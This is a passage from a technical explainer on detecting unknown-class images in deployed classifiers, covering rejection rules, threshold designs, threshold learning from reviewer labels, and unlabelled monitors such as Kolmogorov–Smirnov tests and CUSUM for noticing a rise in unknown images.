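The first term is the risk of a wrong label if the image belongs to a known class. The second term grows with the evidence that the image belongs to no known class. When π = 0, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the classifier never mislabels a known image and reviews are free, the first term is zero and the rule reduces to the cut-off derived above.

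In this invented example, accepting an unknown image or giving a known image the wrong label has a loss of 1, and rejecting any image has a loss of 0.2. The system therefore rejects an image when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds 0.2.

| Photograph | Top probability | Likelihood ratio g | Left side at π = 1% | Left side at π = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shoe at an odd angle | 85% | 0.01 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
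| A shoe that looks like a bag | 75% | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| A dog | 99% | 5 | 0.050 | 1.343 |

The system rejects the bag-like shoe at either share because its label is too uncertain. It accepts the dog at π = 1% but rejects it at π = 25%.

The dog also goes from being the safest of the three photographs to accept at the lower share to by far the most dangerous at the higher share. A system with a single fixed score can't reproduce this change in order, because moving a threshold never reorders the images. So when misclassification matters, the best response to a changing share is to change the weight on g as well as the threshold, which requires one score for doubtful labels and another for unknown images.

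Franc and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional example. Three known classes have bell-curve distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the unknown images cluster narrowly around 3, overlapping the third class. A quarter of the images in the stream are unknown. Each rule must accept at least 70% of known images and at most 20% of unknown ones, and the best rule gives the fewest wrong labels to the known images it accepts.

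| What the rule uses | AUROC | Wrong labels among accepted known images |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 88% | 15.7% |
| Risk of a wrong label only | 76% | can't meet the two limits |
| Both, with a fixed weight | 86% | 14.3% |
| Both, with the best weight | 88% | 13.3% |

The likelihood ratio is the best possible detector of unknown images and ties for the highest AUROC, but it gives the most wrong labels among the rules that meet the limits. An operator who chose a score by AUROC alone could easily prefer it to the fixed-weight combination, which makes fewer mistakes.

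On real photographs, the gain from combining two scores can be tiny. Franc and colleagues combined the top softmax probability with the distance to the nearest training images, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown images. The error among accepted known images was 0.652%, compared with 0.676% for softmax alone and 0.665% for distance alone, a difference of one or two wrong labels per 10,000 images. The gain was small because the classifier already made few errors on the images it accepted.

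### Why softmax confidence can fail at any threshold

Many systems use the top softmax probability to reject both likely misclassifications and unknown images, in effect applying Chow's rule to a stream that contains unknown images. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Suppose an image looks equally like every known class. With three classes, softmax gives each of them 1/3 whether the true chance that the image is unknown is 1% or 99%, because it divides probability only among the known classes.

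If every image has a top probability of 1/3, a threshold above 1/3 rejects them all and one below 1/3 accepts them all. No threshold can help, because the right decision depends on the chance that the image is unknown, and the top probability doesn't contain that information. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the largest logit can also fail, since it contains no information about how unknown images are distributed.

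The example proves that the failure is possible, though softmax confidence did much better than chance in Lee and Kang's ImageNet comparison. Even so, when the share of unknown images rises, an operator who uses softmax confidence can reduce false acceptances only by causing more false rejections, and the tradeoff is rather poor.

Narasimhan and colleagues therefore propose a combined rule of the same form as the one above, using existing scores to estimate its two parts. They tested it on ImageNet with eight sets of unknown images, which made up half of each test. They measured a weighted error that counts accepted unknown images more heavily, averaged over many rejection rates. The version that used a feature-based score for the second part did best on five of the eight sets. On pictures of places, for example, the error fell from 0.227 for softmax alone to 0.191. On the other three sets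 it did worse than softmax alone, and on textures the error rose from 0.220 to 0.252. Adding a second score helps only if that score works on the unknown images being tested.

### Thresholds that ignore the unknown share

The cost rule needs a value for π, which the operator may not know and which may change within days. Another design fixes the false rejection rate and then makes the false acceptance rate as low as possible. To get a false rejection rate of 5%, engineers collect scores for known-class images that the network didn't train on and set τ at the 95th percentile of those scores. In the bell-curve example, this gives τ = 1.64 and a false acceptance rate of 36% at every value of π. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with the same false rejection rate accepts fewer unknown images than a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

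Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, extend this design to misclassified images. They minimise

(1 − α)·(error among accepted known images) + α·(false acceptance rate)

while accepting at least a chosen fraction a of known images. The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much worse false acceptances are. The best rule again adds two terms and rejects when

[1 − max p_k(x)] + (α·a/(1 − α)) · g(x) > λ

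with λ set so that the system accepts the fraction a of known images. Each quantity in this problem is an average within one group of images, so π appears nowhere. Franc and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, because the share is usually unknown and often changes.

A formula without π still involves a judgement about how to balance doubtful labels against unknown images. With α = 0.5 and a = 95%, the weight on g is 0.95. Under the costs in the table of three photographs, the cost rule would use that weight at an unknown share of 54%. At any other share, an operator with those costs would want a different weight.

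The experiments in *SCOD* also show how much performance depends on estimating g well. The measure below is the quantity being minimised, averaged over all acceptance rates and given in per cent, with α = 0.5. Lower values are better. The known classes are the ImageNet classes.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Learned likelihood ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
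| Softmax plus ODIN | 17.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Softmax plus learned likelihood ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

The last rule cuts the measure by about half or more, whereas adding ODIN to softmax barely reduces it. Franc and colleagues learned the ratio by training a small model to distinguish known training images from an unlabelled mixture in which half the images were unknown. A site could collect such a mixture by recording its uploads.

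But the unknown images in that mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test, so the gain would probably shrink if a new kind appeared, as it did for the fitted detectors that Lee and Kang tested. (Without any unknown images to learn from, the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues carries over to this design.)

A fixed threshold also keeps its false rejection rate only while the scores of known images don't shift. If a dirty lens raises those scores by 0.5 in the bell-curve example, the threshold of 1.64 rejects 12.6% of known images instead of 5%. The engineers then need new labelled images of shoes and dresses to reset the threshold.

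### What each design leaves free

A threshold can hold one quantity steady as the unknown share π changes, but the other quantities will change. If the false rejection rate is fixed, the review queue and the fraction of it that is truly unknown both grow with π, as in the second section's example.

An operator may care more about the purity of what gets through. Franc and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a design for this, which requires that at least a fraction κ of accepted images belong to known classes. This is the precision of acceptance, as opposed to the precision of rejection in the earlier arithmetic. Rearranging its definition turns the requirement into a limit on the false acceptance rate FA, given the false rejection rate FR:

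FA ≤ ((1 − π)/π) · (1 − FR) · (1 − κ)/κ

Suppose the site accepts 70% of known images and wants κ = 90%. At π = 1% the limit is above 100%, so the site meets the target even if it accepts every unknown image. The limit drops below 100% when π passes about 7%, and it falls to 23% at π = 25% and 8% at π = 50%. A purity target therefore becomes harder to meet as π rises, and the engineers can't set the threshold for it without an estimate of π.

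Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit total rejections, known and unknown together. This suits a site with a fixed review team, and it reverses the direction the threshold moves. When more unknown images arrive, more scores are high, so the threshold must rise to keep the queue the same length.

Franc and colleagues object in *SCOD* that this design depends on π and therefore can't be used when the share changes. That seems too strong. The best weight on g does depend on π, but the limit on the rejection rate is the easiest limit to enforce, because the rate can be measured without labels. To reject 10% of images, the software can set τ at the 90th percentile of recent scores.

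A fourth option caps the false acceptance rate. The table compares all four options on the bell-curve example. Each cell lists three values, for π = 1%, 25% and 50%.

| Design | Threshold | False acceptance rate | Reviews per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, equal costs | 3.30, 1.55, 1.00 | 90%, 33%, 16% | 15, 2,140, 5,000 |
| False rejection rate of 5% | 1.64 throughout | 36% throughout | 559, 1,972, 3,444 |
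| 10% of all images rejected | 1.32, 2.33, 2.85 | 25%, 63%, 80% | 1,000 throughout |
| False acceptance rate of 5% | 0.36 throughout | 5% throughout | 3,672, 5,085, 6,557 |

The cost rule suits an operator who can put a price on each mistake, can hire reviewers when the queue grows, and has at least a rough estimate of π. A fixed false rejection rate makes more sense on a shopping site where sellers complain if the software holds back their ordinary shoes, particularly if π changes too quickly to estimate. A fixed total suits a team that can't grow, but the system then accepts the largest fraction of unknown images when they are most common, letting through 80% of them at π = 50%.

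The last row is for settings such as medical diagnosis, where a confident label on an unfamiliar disease could do serious harm. It requires a lot of human review at every unknown share. At π = 1%, people review 3,672 images, more than a third of the total, and only 95 of them are unknown.

### Learning the threshold from reviewers' labels

A cap on the false acceptance rate has another difficulty. The right threshold doesn't depend on π, but engineers can't compute it from known images alone. They need to know how unknown images score, and those images arrive only after deployment. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use the labels that reviewers produce anyway. The procedure, restated for a score that is higher for unknown images, is:

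1. Begin by rejecting every image, so that a person labels all of them.
2. When a new image arrives, send it to a person if its score is above the current threshold. If the score is below it, accept the image but still send it to a person with probability p, which was 20% in the experiments.
3. Estimate the false acceptance rate at every candidate threshold from the unknown images that people have found so far. An unknown image found by a spot check counts 1/p times, or five times here, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
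4. Add a safety margin to each estimate, and choose the highest threshold at which the total is still within the cap.
5. Repeat with the next image.

The spot checks in the second step are essential because without them, people would label only rejected images, and the system would get no labels for the unknown images it accepts.

The margin has roughly the form

ψ = C·√( [log log N + log(1/δ)] / N )

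where N is the number of unknown images found, C is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow, because the software looks at the estimate after every image and has many chances to be fooled by a lucky run. This margin holds for all thresholds and all times at once. It also allows for the fact that earlier thresholds determine which images receive labels.

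Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the actual false acceptance rate stays within the cap at all later times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the stream's distributions don't change. It also doesn't strictly cover the version they tested, because the theoretical margin was too cautious to be practical and they replaced its constants with smaller ones chosen by simulation.

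On CIFAR-10, the tested version kept the false acceptance rate below a 5% cap. With the usual fixed threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, the rate stayed far above the cap.

The unknown share affects how long this takes. On simulated scores with a cap of 5%, the system needed the following number of images before it could accept anything automatically:

| Unknown share | Images before the first automatic acceptance | Unknown images among them (approximate) |
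|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The last column, the product of the first two, is nearly constant. The system needs about 354 unknown images before the margin is small enough, however long they take to arrive. At 20 seconds per image, labelling would take about 10 hours if 20% of uploads are unknown and 79 hours if 2.5% are. At 1%, people would have to label roughly 35,000 uploads, which would take almost 200 hours.

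After that start, a change in the unknown share π alone is fairly harmless. The target threshold stays the same, and a rise in π speeds up learning. But if the kind of unknown image changes, the old examples bias the estimate.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested such a change with a stream of 100,000 images. Halfway through, they switched the unknown images from digits, house numbers and textures to scenes and objects that are harder to tell from CIFAR-10. The false acceptance rate rose above the cap until the system had seen enough of the new images. Using only a window of the most recent unknown images shortened this period, but a short window keeps the margin wide, so the system continues to reject more known images than necessary.

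The window holds a fixed number of unknown images, so the number of uploads it covers depends on π. A window of 5,000 covers at least 25,000 uploads at a share of 20%, but at least 500,000 at a share of 1%. On a site where unknown images are rare, an old kind of unknown image could stay in the window for a very long time.

### Updating the score as well

If the score separates known and unknown images poorly, no threshold can keep false acceptances low without rejecting a lot of shoes. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, let the system replace its score during deployment. ASAT stands for "adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold". It collects labels as its predecessor does, with the same spot checks. Each time people have found enough new unknown images, 100 at first and up to 1,000 later, it trains a small network on the classifier's features to minimise

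−(acceptance rate for known images) + β·(false acceptance rate)

with β = 1.5. Both rates are step functions of the score, so the training program uses smooth approximations to them. The training also produces a threshold, but ASAT discards it, since nothing guarantees that it respects the cap. It then finds a safe threshold for the new score by the earlier method, and adopts the new score only if this clearly raises the acceptance rate for known images.

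With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, both methods kept false acceptances below 5% while the kind of unknown image stayed the same. ASAT was slower to start because its margin must allow for several scores instead of one, but by the end of the stream it accepted far more known images than the other method. Yamada and colleagues report an improvement of over 40% in that acceptance rate when both methods began with the energy score.

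In a simulation with unknown shares from 5% to 40%, the share had a large effect on how long ASAT took to start accepting images automatically, but little effect on its final acceptance rates. ASAT needed about 10,100 images before its first automatic acceptance at the lowest share and about 1,300 at the highest, which is about 500 unknown images in both cases. After 100,000 images, the false acceptance rate was between 3.7% and 4.4%, and the acceptance rate for known images was between 85.7% and 87.9%, against a theoretical best of 89.1%.

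When 20% of the images were unknown and people spot-checked a fifth of accepted images, they labelled about 46,000 of the 100,000 images. Cutting the spot checks to 5% reduced this to about 36,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the remaining work was unavoidable, since 20,000 of the images were unknown and the system is supposed to send nearly all of those to a person. A stricter cap requires far more labelling. With a cap of 1% instead of 5%, the system first accepted an image automatically after about 66,000 images instead of 2,500.

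The proof for ASAT covers a more careful variant than the one used in these experiments. That variant keeps using the old score while it tests the new one on images that arrived after the new score was trained. The version in the experiments deploys the new score at once and reuses the training images to estimate the false acceptance rate. This estimate could be too optimistic, since a network usually does better on images it has trained on, but the measured rates stayed within the cap as long as the stream was stable.

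When the unknown images changed from far to near, ASAT temporarily exceeded the cap. In a switch from scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, it initially exceeded the cap by more than the fixed-score method did, because its score had specialised in scenes. It recovered quickly and then accepted more known images than the fixed-score method. ASAT did not exceed the cap when the unknown images changed from near to far.

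Both methods also assume that reviewers label images correctly, which is doubtful for borderline images like those in the data-centre photographs of Lobandi and colleagues. If reviewers file an unfamiliar part under a known class, the estimate of the false acceptance rate leaves it out. The parts they misfile are likely to be the near unknowns that the classifier also accepts, so the estimate would tend to be too low and the system would look safer than it is.

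## How can a rise in unknown images be noticed without labels?

Measuring accuracy requires the correct labels, and uploads to a shopping site arrive without them. Reviewers label the images that the system rejects, but they never see the unknown images that it accepts. An operator who wants an early warning therefore has to use numbers that the software computes for every image, such as the unknown score.

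The simplest alarm would go off whenever a single image has a high unknown score. With the error rates used earlier (5% false rejection and 50% false acceptance) and an unknown share of 1%, it would go off about once every 18 images, usually for an ordinary shoe, dress or bag. Jafarzadeh and colleagues call this kind of rule useless. Even some training images would set it off, so a system that retrained after every low-confidence image would always be training.

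An alarm triggered by a single unknown image can't show that the share of unknown images has risen, even if the detector is perfect. A site where 1% of uploads are unknown normally receives 100 of them in every 10,000. A rise appears only as an increase in how often high scores occur, so a monitor has to look at many images together.

### A stream with a planted change

Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested such monitors on streams in which they knew exactly when the share of unknown images rose. Their classifier was an EfficientNet-B3, which labels 79.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They treated ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known and took the unknown images from an older edition of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had counted 360 classes that appear only in that edition, but many were known classes under another name or close relatives of them, such as ax and hatchet. Jafarzadeh and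 colleagues removed these overlaps with a classifier and a human check, which left 166 classes.

Each test is a stream of 4,000 images. The first 2,000 include 20 unknown images, a share of 1%. In the other 2,000, the share is between 2% and 25%. Each of the 24 whole percentages in this range has 10,000 tests. The monitor processes the images in batches of 100, so it should raise the alarm at the 21st batch. An earlier alarm counts as false, and a later one as late.

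The baseline monitor averages the top softmax probability over each batch and raises an alarm when the average falls below a limit. It misses any change that leaves the average where it was, so Jafarzadeh and colleagues also compare the spread. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the top probability on the training images, and μ and σ the same quantities for the batch. The monitor computes

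D = log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½

and raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the means and spreads agree. Suppose m = 0.80 and s = 0.25. If a batch's mean drops to 0.75 with the same spread, D is 0.02. If the mean stays at 0.80 and the standard deviation grows to 0.35, D is 0.14, and the baseline monitor would have missed this batch entirely. Chance alone gives D an average of about 0.01 in batches of 100, if the scores really follow a bell curve. They don't quite, because top probabilities pile up near 100% and can't exceed it. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore treat the distribution as a truncated bell curve, which is still an approximation.

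They apply the same formula to scores from the extreme value machine, which estimates the probability that an image lies inside the boundary of a known class. They also designed a separate rule for these scores. Let u_i be one minus the highest such probability for image i. For a batch of N images, the rule computes

ε = max{ 0, (1/N)·Σ max(0, u_i − Δ) − ρ(1 − Δ) }

where Δ is a cut-off and ρ is the unknown share that the operator expects. Images with u_i below Δ add nothing to the sum. The subtracted term is the most that the expected unknown images could contribute. With Δ = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, it is 0.005. If two images in a batch of 100 have u = 0.8 and u = 0.9, the average excess is 0.007 and ε is 0.002. If ten images have u = 0.9, ε is 0.035. D also grows when a batch is unusually easy, but ε grows only when more images look unknown, so it gives the direction of the change.

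Every one of these monitors keeps its most extreme value so far, which means that an alarm stays on until somebody resets it.

The divergence monitors and the extreme-value rule performed about equally well when limits were chosen to catch as many rises from 1% to 2% in the share of unknown images as possible. The baseline caught by far the fewest changes. The monitors built on extreme-value scores did clearly better than the divergence on softmax scores when batches had 20 or 25 images and limits kept false detections to 1%. Combining both kinds of score in one two-dimensional formula hardly helped.

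Even when the share of unknown images jumped to 25%, no monitor always raised the alarm in the first changed batch. With limits strict enough to avoid all false alarms, the best monitor missed the change in 5.68% of tests.

That figure probably doesn't describe the smallest rises. If unknown images arrive at random, even a monitor that counts them perfectly in each batch would miss nearly every rise from 1% to 2%. Every setting has 200,000 batches of 100 images before the change, and at a share of 1%, at least one of those batches will probably contain eight unknown images. To avoid all false alarms, the monitor must therefore raise an alarm only at nine or more. At a share of 2%, only about one batch in 5,000 contains that many. The monitor could do better only if the researchers had spread the unknown images evenly over the batches.

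The test is also favourable in other ways. The same 166 unknown classes appear before and after the change, the known images do not change in appearance, and the researchers tuned the limits on streams that contained unknown images. The test shows that a monitor can detect a rise in the share of unknown images when nothing else changes.

### How many images does an alarm need?

A monitor that only counts rejections is easy to analyse. With the same error rates, the review-queue formula from the second section gives a rejection rate of 5.45% at a share of 1% and 7.25% at a share of 5%. The monitor has to tell these two rates apart despite the random variation from batch to batch. If r₀ is the old rate and r₁ the new one, the standard formula for the number of images is

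n = [ 1.645·√(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 1.282·√(r₁(1 − r₁)) ]² / (r₁ − r₀)²

The constant 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 1.282 sets a 90% chance of an alarm when the share has risen.

| Share rises from 1% to | Rejection rate | Images needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.90% | 22,500 |
| 5% | 7.25% | 1,500 |
| 10% | 9.50% | 340 |
| 25% | 16.25% | 60 |

Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of images needed to detect it, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. Collecting 1,500 images takes under four hours at a site with 10,000 uploads a day, but a month at a clinic that takes 50 photographs a day.

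A better unknown score reduces the number of images needed to notice a rise. If the score caught 95% of unknown images instead of half, at the same false rejection rate, about 450 images would be enough to notice a rise from 1% to 5%. Reducing false rejections to 1% would help almost as much, lowering the number to about 490, because most of the random variation comes from known images that the system rejects by mistake.

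### Comparing whole distributions

Counting rejections reduces each score to a yes or a no, and it can miss changes in scores that stay on one side of the threshold. Other monitors compare the full distribution of scores in a batch with a reference distribution from a period when the system worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the usual choice when there is one number per image. If F_ref(z) is the fraction of reference images with a score of at most z, and F_batch(z) is the same fraction in the batch, the test uses the largest gap between them:

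G = max over z of |F_batch(z) − F_ref(z)|

For a batch of m images and a much larger reference set, the limit for a false alarm rate of α is approximately √(log(2/α)/(2m)). With α = 5% and 1,000 images, it is 4.3 percentage points. The limit doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the test works for overconfident classifiers too.

This generality has a price when only the unknown share changes. The mixture formula from the first section gives

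F_batch(z) − F_ref(z) ≈ (π₁ − π₀)·(F_unknown(z) − F_known(z))

so the gap between the two groups shrinks in proportion to the change in the share. In the bell-curve example of the previous section, the largest gap between known and unknown images is 68 points. A rise from 1% to 5% moves the distribution of the whole stream by only 2.7 points, and a batch needs about 2,500 images before the limit is that low. With the same scores and a false rejection rate of 5%, a simple count of rejections would detect the rise with about 950 images. The count does better because it tests for one particular change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test spreads its sensitivity over every possible change in the scores.

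Many monitors run such tests on all the outputs of a classifier. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) introduced the name "black-box shift detection" for tests on a classifier's predictions, which require no access to its internals. A common version runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's softmax probability and divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, since each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe this version in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. With 1,000 classes and batches of 1,000 images, the division raises the limit for an alarm from 4.3 to 7.3 points. Even so, when Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of condensing images before a test in *Failing Loudly*, the outputs of an already trained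 classifier worked best.

Recent experiments show the same dilution with altered images, and the arithmetic is the same for unknown ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the *Failing Loudly* tests with rotated, shifted and zoomed images. The tests typically detected the change with samples of 200 or more when all images were altered, and 500 or more when half were. When a tenth were altered, the tests didn't detect the change at any sample size tried. *USAD* (2026) tests for images that an attacker has manipulated. When such images made up 10% of a batch, its detection rate rose from 65% with batches of 50 to 96% with batches of 1,000. At 1% or 2%, every method it compared had limited power.

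A rise in far unknowns is easier to detect. *TASTE* (2026) used test sets of 10,000 images, in which up to 20% were pictures of clothing and the rest were handwritten digits. Its test combines a classifier's behaviour with a model of the familiar data, and had high power at all the mixing levels. A rise of a few percentage points is therefore detectable when the batch is large and the unknown images look very different from the familiar ones. It would be much harder to detect with near unknowns that mostly get scores similar to those of shoes.

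A small batch can be enough to detect a shift when every image in it has changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested free monitoring software on another with matching classes. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98% to 84% on the new collection. One test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions, had a high detection rate even in windows of 16 images, while scores for single images had AUROCs of only 71% to 77%. The detection rate covers only windows from the new collection, so it doesn't show how often the test would raise false alarms on familiar images. Almansour and Tonguz note that the delay includes the wait for a window to fill, but they time only the computation.

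### Checking as the images arrive

A batch test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 20 batches without any change. For a monitor that never stops, researchers therefore use two other measures, which Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) define in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. The average run length is the expected number of images before a false alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the expected number of images between a change and the alarm, given that the alarm comes after the change. A stricter alarm threshold increases both measures.

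CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic method from the 1950s that needs no batches. After each image x_t it updates a running total

S_t = max{ 0, S_{t−1} + log[ P_after(x_t) / P_before(x_t) ] }

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit b. Images that are more typical of the changed stream increase the total and the others reduce it. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that would hide a later change. If the monitor only records rejections, and engineers tune it to a rise from 1% to 5%, a rejected image adds log(7.25/5.45), or 0.285, and an accepted one subtracts 0.019.

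The table compares three monitors that count rejections, using the error rates above. Each monitor's limit gives about one false alarm per 30,000 images, and the change happens at the start of a batch. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Monitor | Average delay, rise to 5% | Average delay, rise to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100, alarm at 13 rejections | 3,500 images | 120 images |
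| Batches of 1,500, alarm at 97 rejections | 1,700 images | 1,500 images |
| CUSUM, tuned to a rise to 5% | 1,200 images | 150 images |

Small batches reveal a large rise quickly but a small one slowly, and large batches delay every alarm until they fill up. CUSUM does well with both large and small rises, so it suits an operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be. Reducing its false alarms from one in 30,000 images to one in 300,000 increases the average delay after a rise to 5% only from 1,200 images to about 2,000.

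The formula requires P_after, the distribution of images after the change, which an operator rarely knows. *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* (2026) estimates the necessary quantities from sample images, and its method reduced the delay by 6.3% to 12.6% compared with an earlier method of the same family. But the method needs samples from both before and after the change, so it helps mainly with changes that engineers expect, such as the return of last year's pet craze. In the paper's experiments, a simpler CUSUM set for one false alarm in 2,000 observations produced one in 3,709, so comparing its delay with that of a method that met the target exactly would understate its performance.

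Zhou and colleagues let the monitor learn what the change looks like while it runs. They describe the procedure as a game of betting:

1. Before each new image, the software uses past images to choose a function f_t that should be high after a change and low before it.
2. When the image X_t arrives, the software computes the return r_t = f_t(X_t) − (average of f_t over a calibration set), where the calibration set contains images from before any change.
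3. It updates its evidence with M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})·(1 + λ_t·r_t), where λ_t is the size of the bet and M_0 = 0.
4. It raises an alarm when M_t reaches a limit, for instance 30,000.

If nothing has changed, the return is zero on average, whatever function f_t the software chose. M_t then grows by one per image on average, so the expected wait until it reaches 30,000 is at least 30,000 images. The operator can therefore check after every image, and the software can revise its guess at any time, without causing extra false alarms. The software must choose f_t without using the calibration set, because otherwise the average return could be positive even when nothing has changed.

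The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, though 30 calibration items were enough to control false alarms in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. On three real streams of text or images, monitors that learned detected changes sooner than fixed monitors with the same false alarm level. The theory also assumes that images arrive independently. A seller who uploads fifty photographs of one belt violates this assumption and could set off an alarm even if the long-run share of unknown images hasn't changed.

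*Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) trains a second classifier to tell new images from training images. If the two groups have the same distribution, this classifier can't be right more than half the time on average. The method tests the classifier on each new image before training on it, so no images need to be set aside for testing. It raises an alarm when the classifier's accuracy over a recent window differs from 50% by more than would be expected by chance.

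One of their experiments resembles a rise in unknown images. They began the stream with 60 of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds and then introduced the other 60, which would be near unknowns for a classifier that had learned only the first 60. When the stream switched completely to the new breeds, the method needed 190 images to reach a detection rate of 80%. When the share of new breeds instead rose by 20 percentage points every 200 images, the method needed 620 images to reach that detection rate, and by then the share was 80%.

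Jang and colleagues prove a bound on the false alarm rate at each check, not over the whole life of the monitor. They chose a per-check bound so that the monitor stays sensitive to late or gradual changes. In the dog-breed tests, the false alarm rate stayed below 1% at each time they examined. Even that rate would produce many false alarms over thousands of checks. An operator who wants a guaranteed run length should therefore use an approach like CUSUM or betting, or lower the permitted rate as the checks accumulate.

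### What an alarm leaves open

All these tests can show that the images or scores have changed, but not why. As in the second section's example of a dirty lens, blurrier photographs can raise the rejection rate as much as extra unknown images do. This invented example compares several causes:

| What happened | Unknown share | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
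| Nothing | 1% | 5% | 50% | 5.45% |
| More unknown images | 5% | 5% | 50% | 7.25% |
| Blurrier photographs of known classes | 1% | 6.82% | 50% | 7.25% |
| More bags, fewer shoes and dresses | 1% | 6.82% | 50% | 7.25% |
| More unknown images, of a nearer kind | 5% | 5% | 86% | 5.45% |

The fourth row assumes that the system rejects 13% of bags and 3% of other known products, and that bags grow from 20% to 38% of known-class images. A monitor that counts rejections raises the same alarm in the three middle rows. It raises no alarm in the last row, even though the unknown share has risen fivefold, because the system accepts most of the new unknown images. This is the worst case for the operator because the extra wrong labels go straight to users.

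Full score distributions contain more information than a count, but they don't remove the ambiguity. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted test images by how much their content and style differed from the known images, and found that some detectors also gave high unknown scores to familiar content in a very different style. Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether unknown images have become more common or known images have changed, as the next section explains.

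Running several monitors together narrows down what may have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues tested two kinds on medical images. Tests on the classifier's outputs were better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, while tests on general image features were better at detecting a new scanner. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

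They used this difference to diagnose the cause of an alarm. After an alarm, their software estimates the new class balance from the classifier's outputs and resamples the reference images to match it. If their features then match those of the new images, the change in class balance caused the alarm. If the features still differ, the appearance of the images has changed, and a further test on the outputs shows whether the class balance changed as well. The procedure assumes that every image belongs to a known class. Images of a new disease would probably still cause a difference in the features after resampling, and the software would then attribute the difference to a change of scanner or patients.

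*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) has a similar result for decisions that a language model makes about text, and it does include new classes. A CUSUM on the estimated risk of error detected the change in every stream where new classes replaced the old ones, after seven items on average. It never detected a change in the balance of known classes, because each item still looked familiar. A test on the frequencies of the predicted labels caught 95% of those changes, after 37 items on average. If only the label test goes off, the likely cause is therefore a change in the balance of known classes. New classes usually set off both, but so did a change of subject matter, so two alarms together don't identify the cause.

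A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this by constructing changes to a classifier's features that don't affect its logits. The last layer computes the logits as z = W·h + b from the features h, so adding any δ with W·δ = 0 to h leaves z unchanged. Many such changes were possible in their chest X-ray networks, which had 1,024 features and only 18 outputs. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six cases where they added one, while a monitor on the logits raised none.

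Across 30 ordinary alterations such as blur and noise, the feature monitor raised alarms in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because an alarm on a harmless change wastes a reviewer's time, but a blur that hasn't yet affected the logits may be the first sign of a failing camera. The shift in the average predicted probability gave the best forecast of how much the quality of the probabilities would fall. Both networks performed poorly on these X-rays even before the alterations, so the ranking might differ for a stronger classifier.

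Some newer monitors are designed to raise an alarm only for changes that matter. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between plausible versions of a model to detect changes that make it worse, and is meant to ignore other changes. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs. *WATCH* (2025) lets engineers specify a change in appearance that they expect and can correct for, then tests whether the data depart from the expected change. A site that expects dim phone pictures every winter could use it to avoid an annual false alarm, but an alarm could still mean either that the correction was poor or that the correct labels had changed.

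The quickest way to find the cause is to label some images. A reviewer needs about 130 randomly chosen uploads to tell a 5% share of unknown images from a 1% share, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% chance of detection as before. The unlabelled count needs about 1,500. Labelling 130 images at 20 seconds each takes about 45 minutes. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected images. While labelling, the reviewer can also see whether the shoes are blurred or bags have become more common.

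## Can the unknown share itself be measured without labels?

An alarm shows that something has changed, but an operator who wants to set a threshold or plan a review team needs a figure for the unknown share π. The cheapest estimate starts from the rejection rate R, which the software can count. By the review-queue formula from the second section, R = (1 − π)·FR + π·(1 − FA), and solving for π gives

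π̂ = (R − FR) / (1 − FA − FR)

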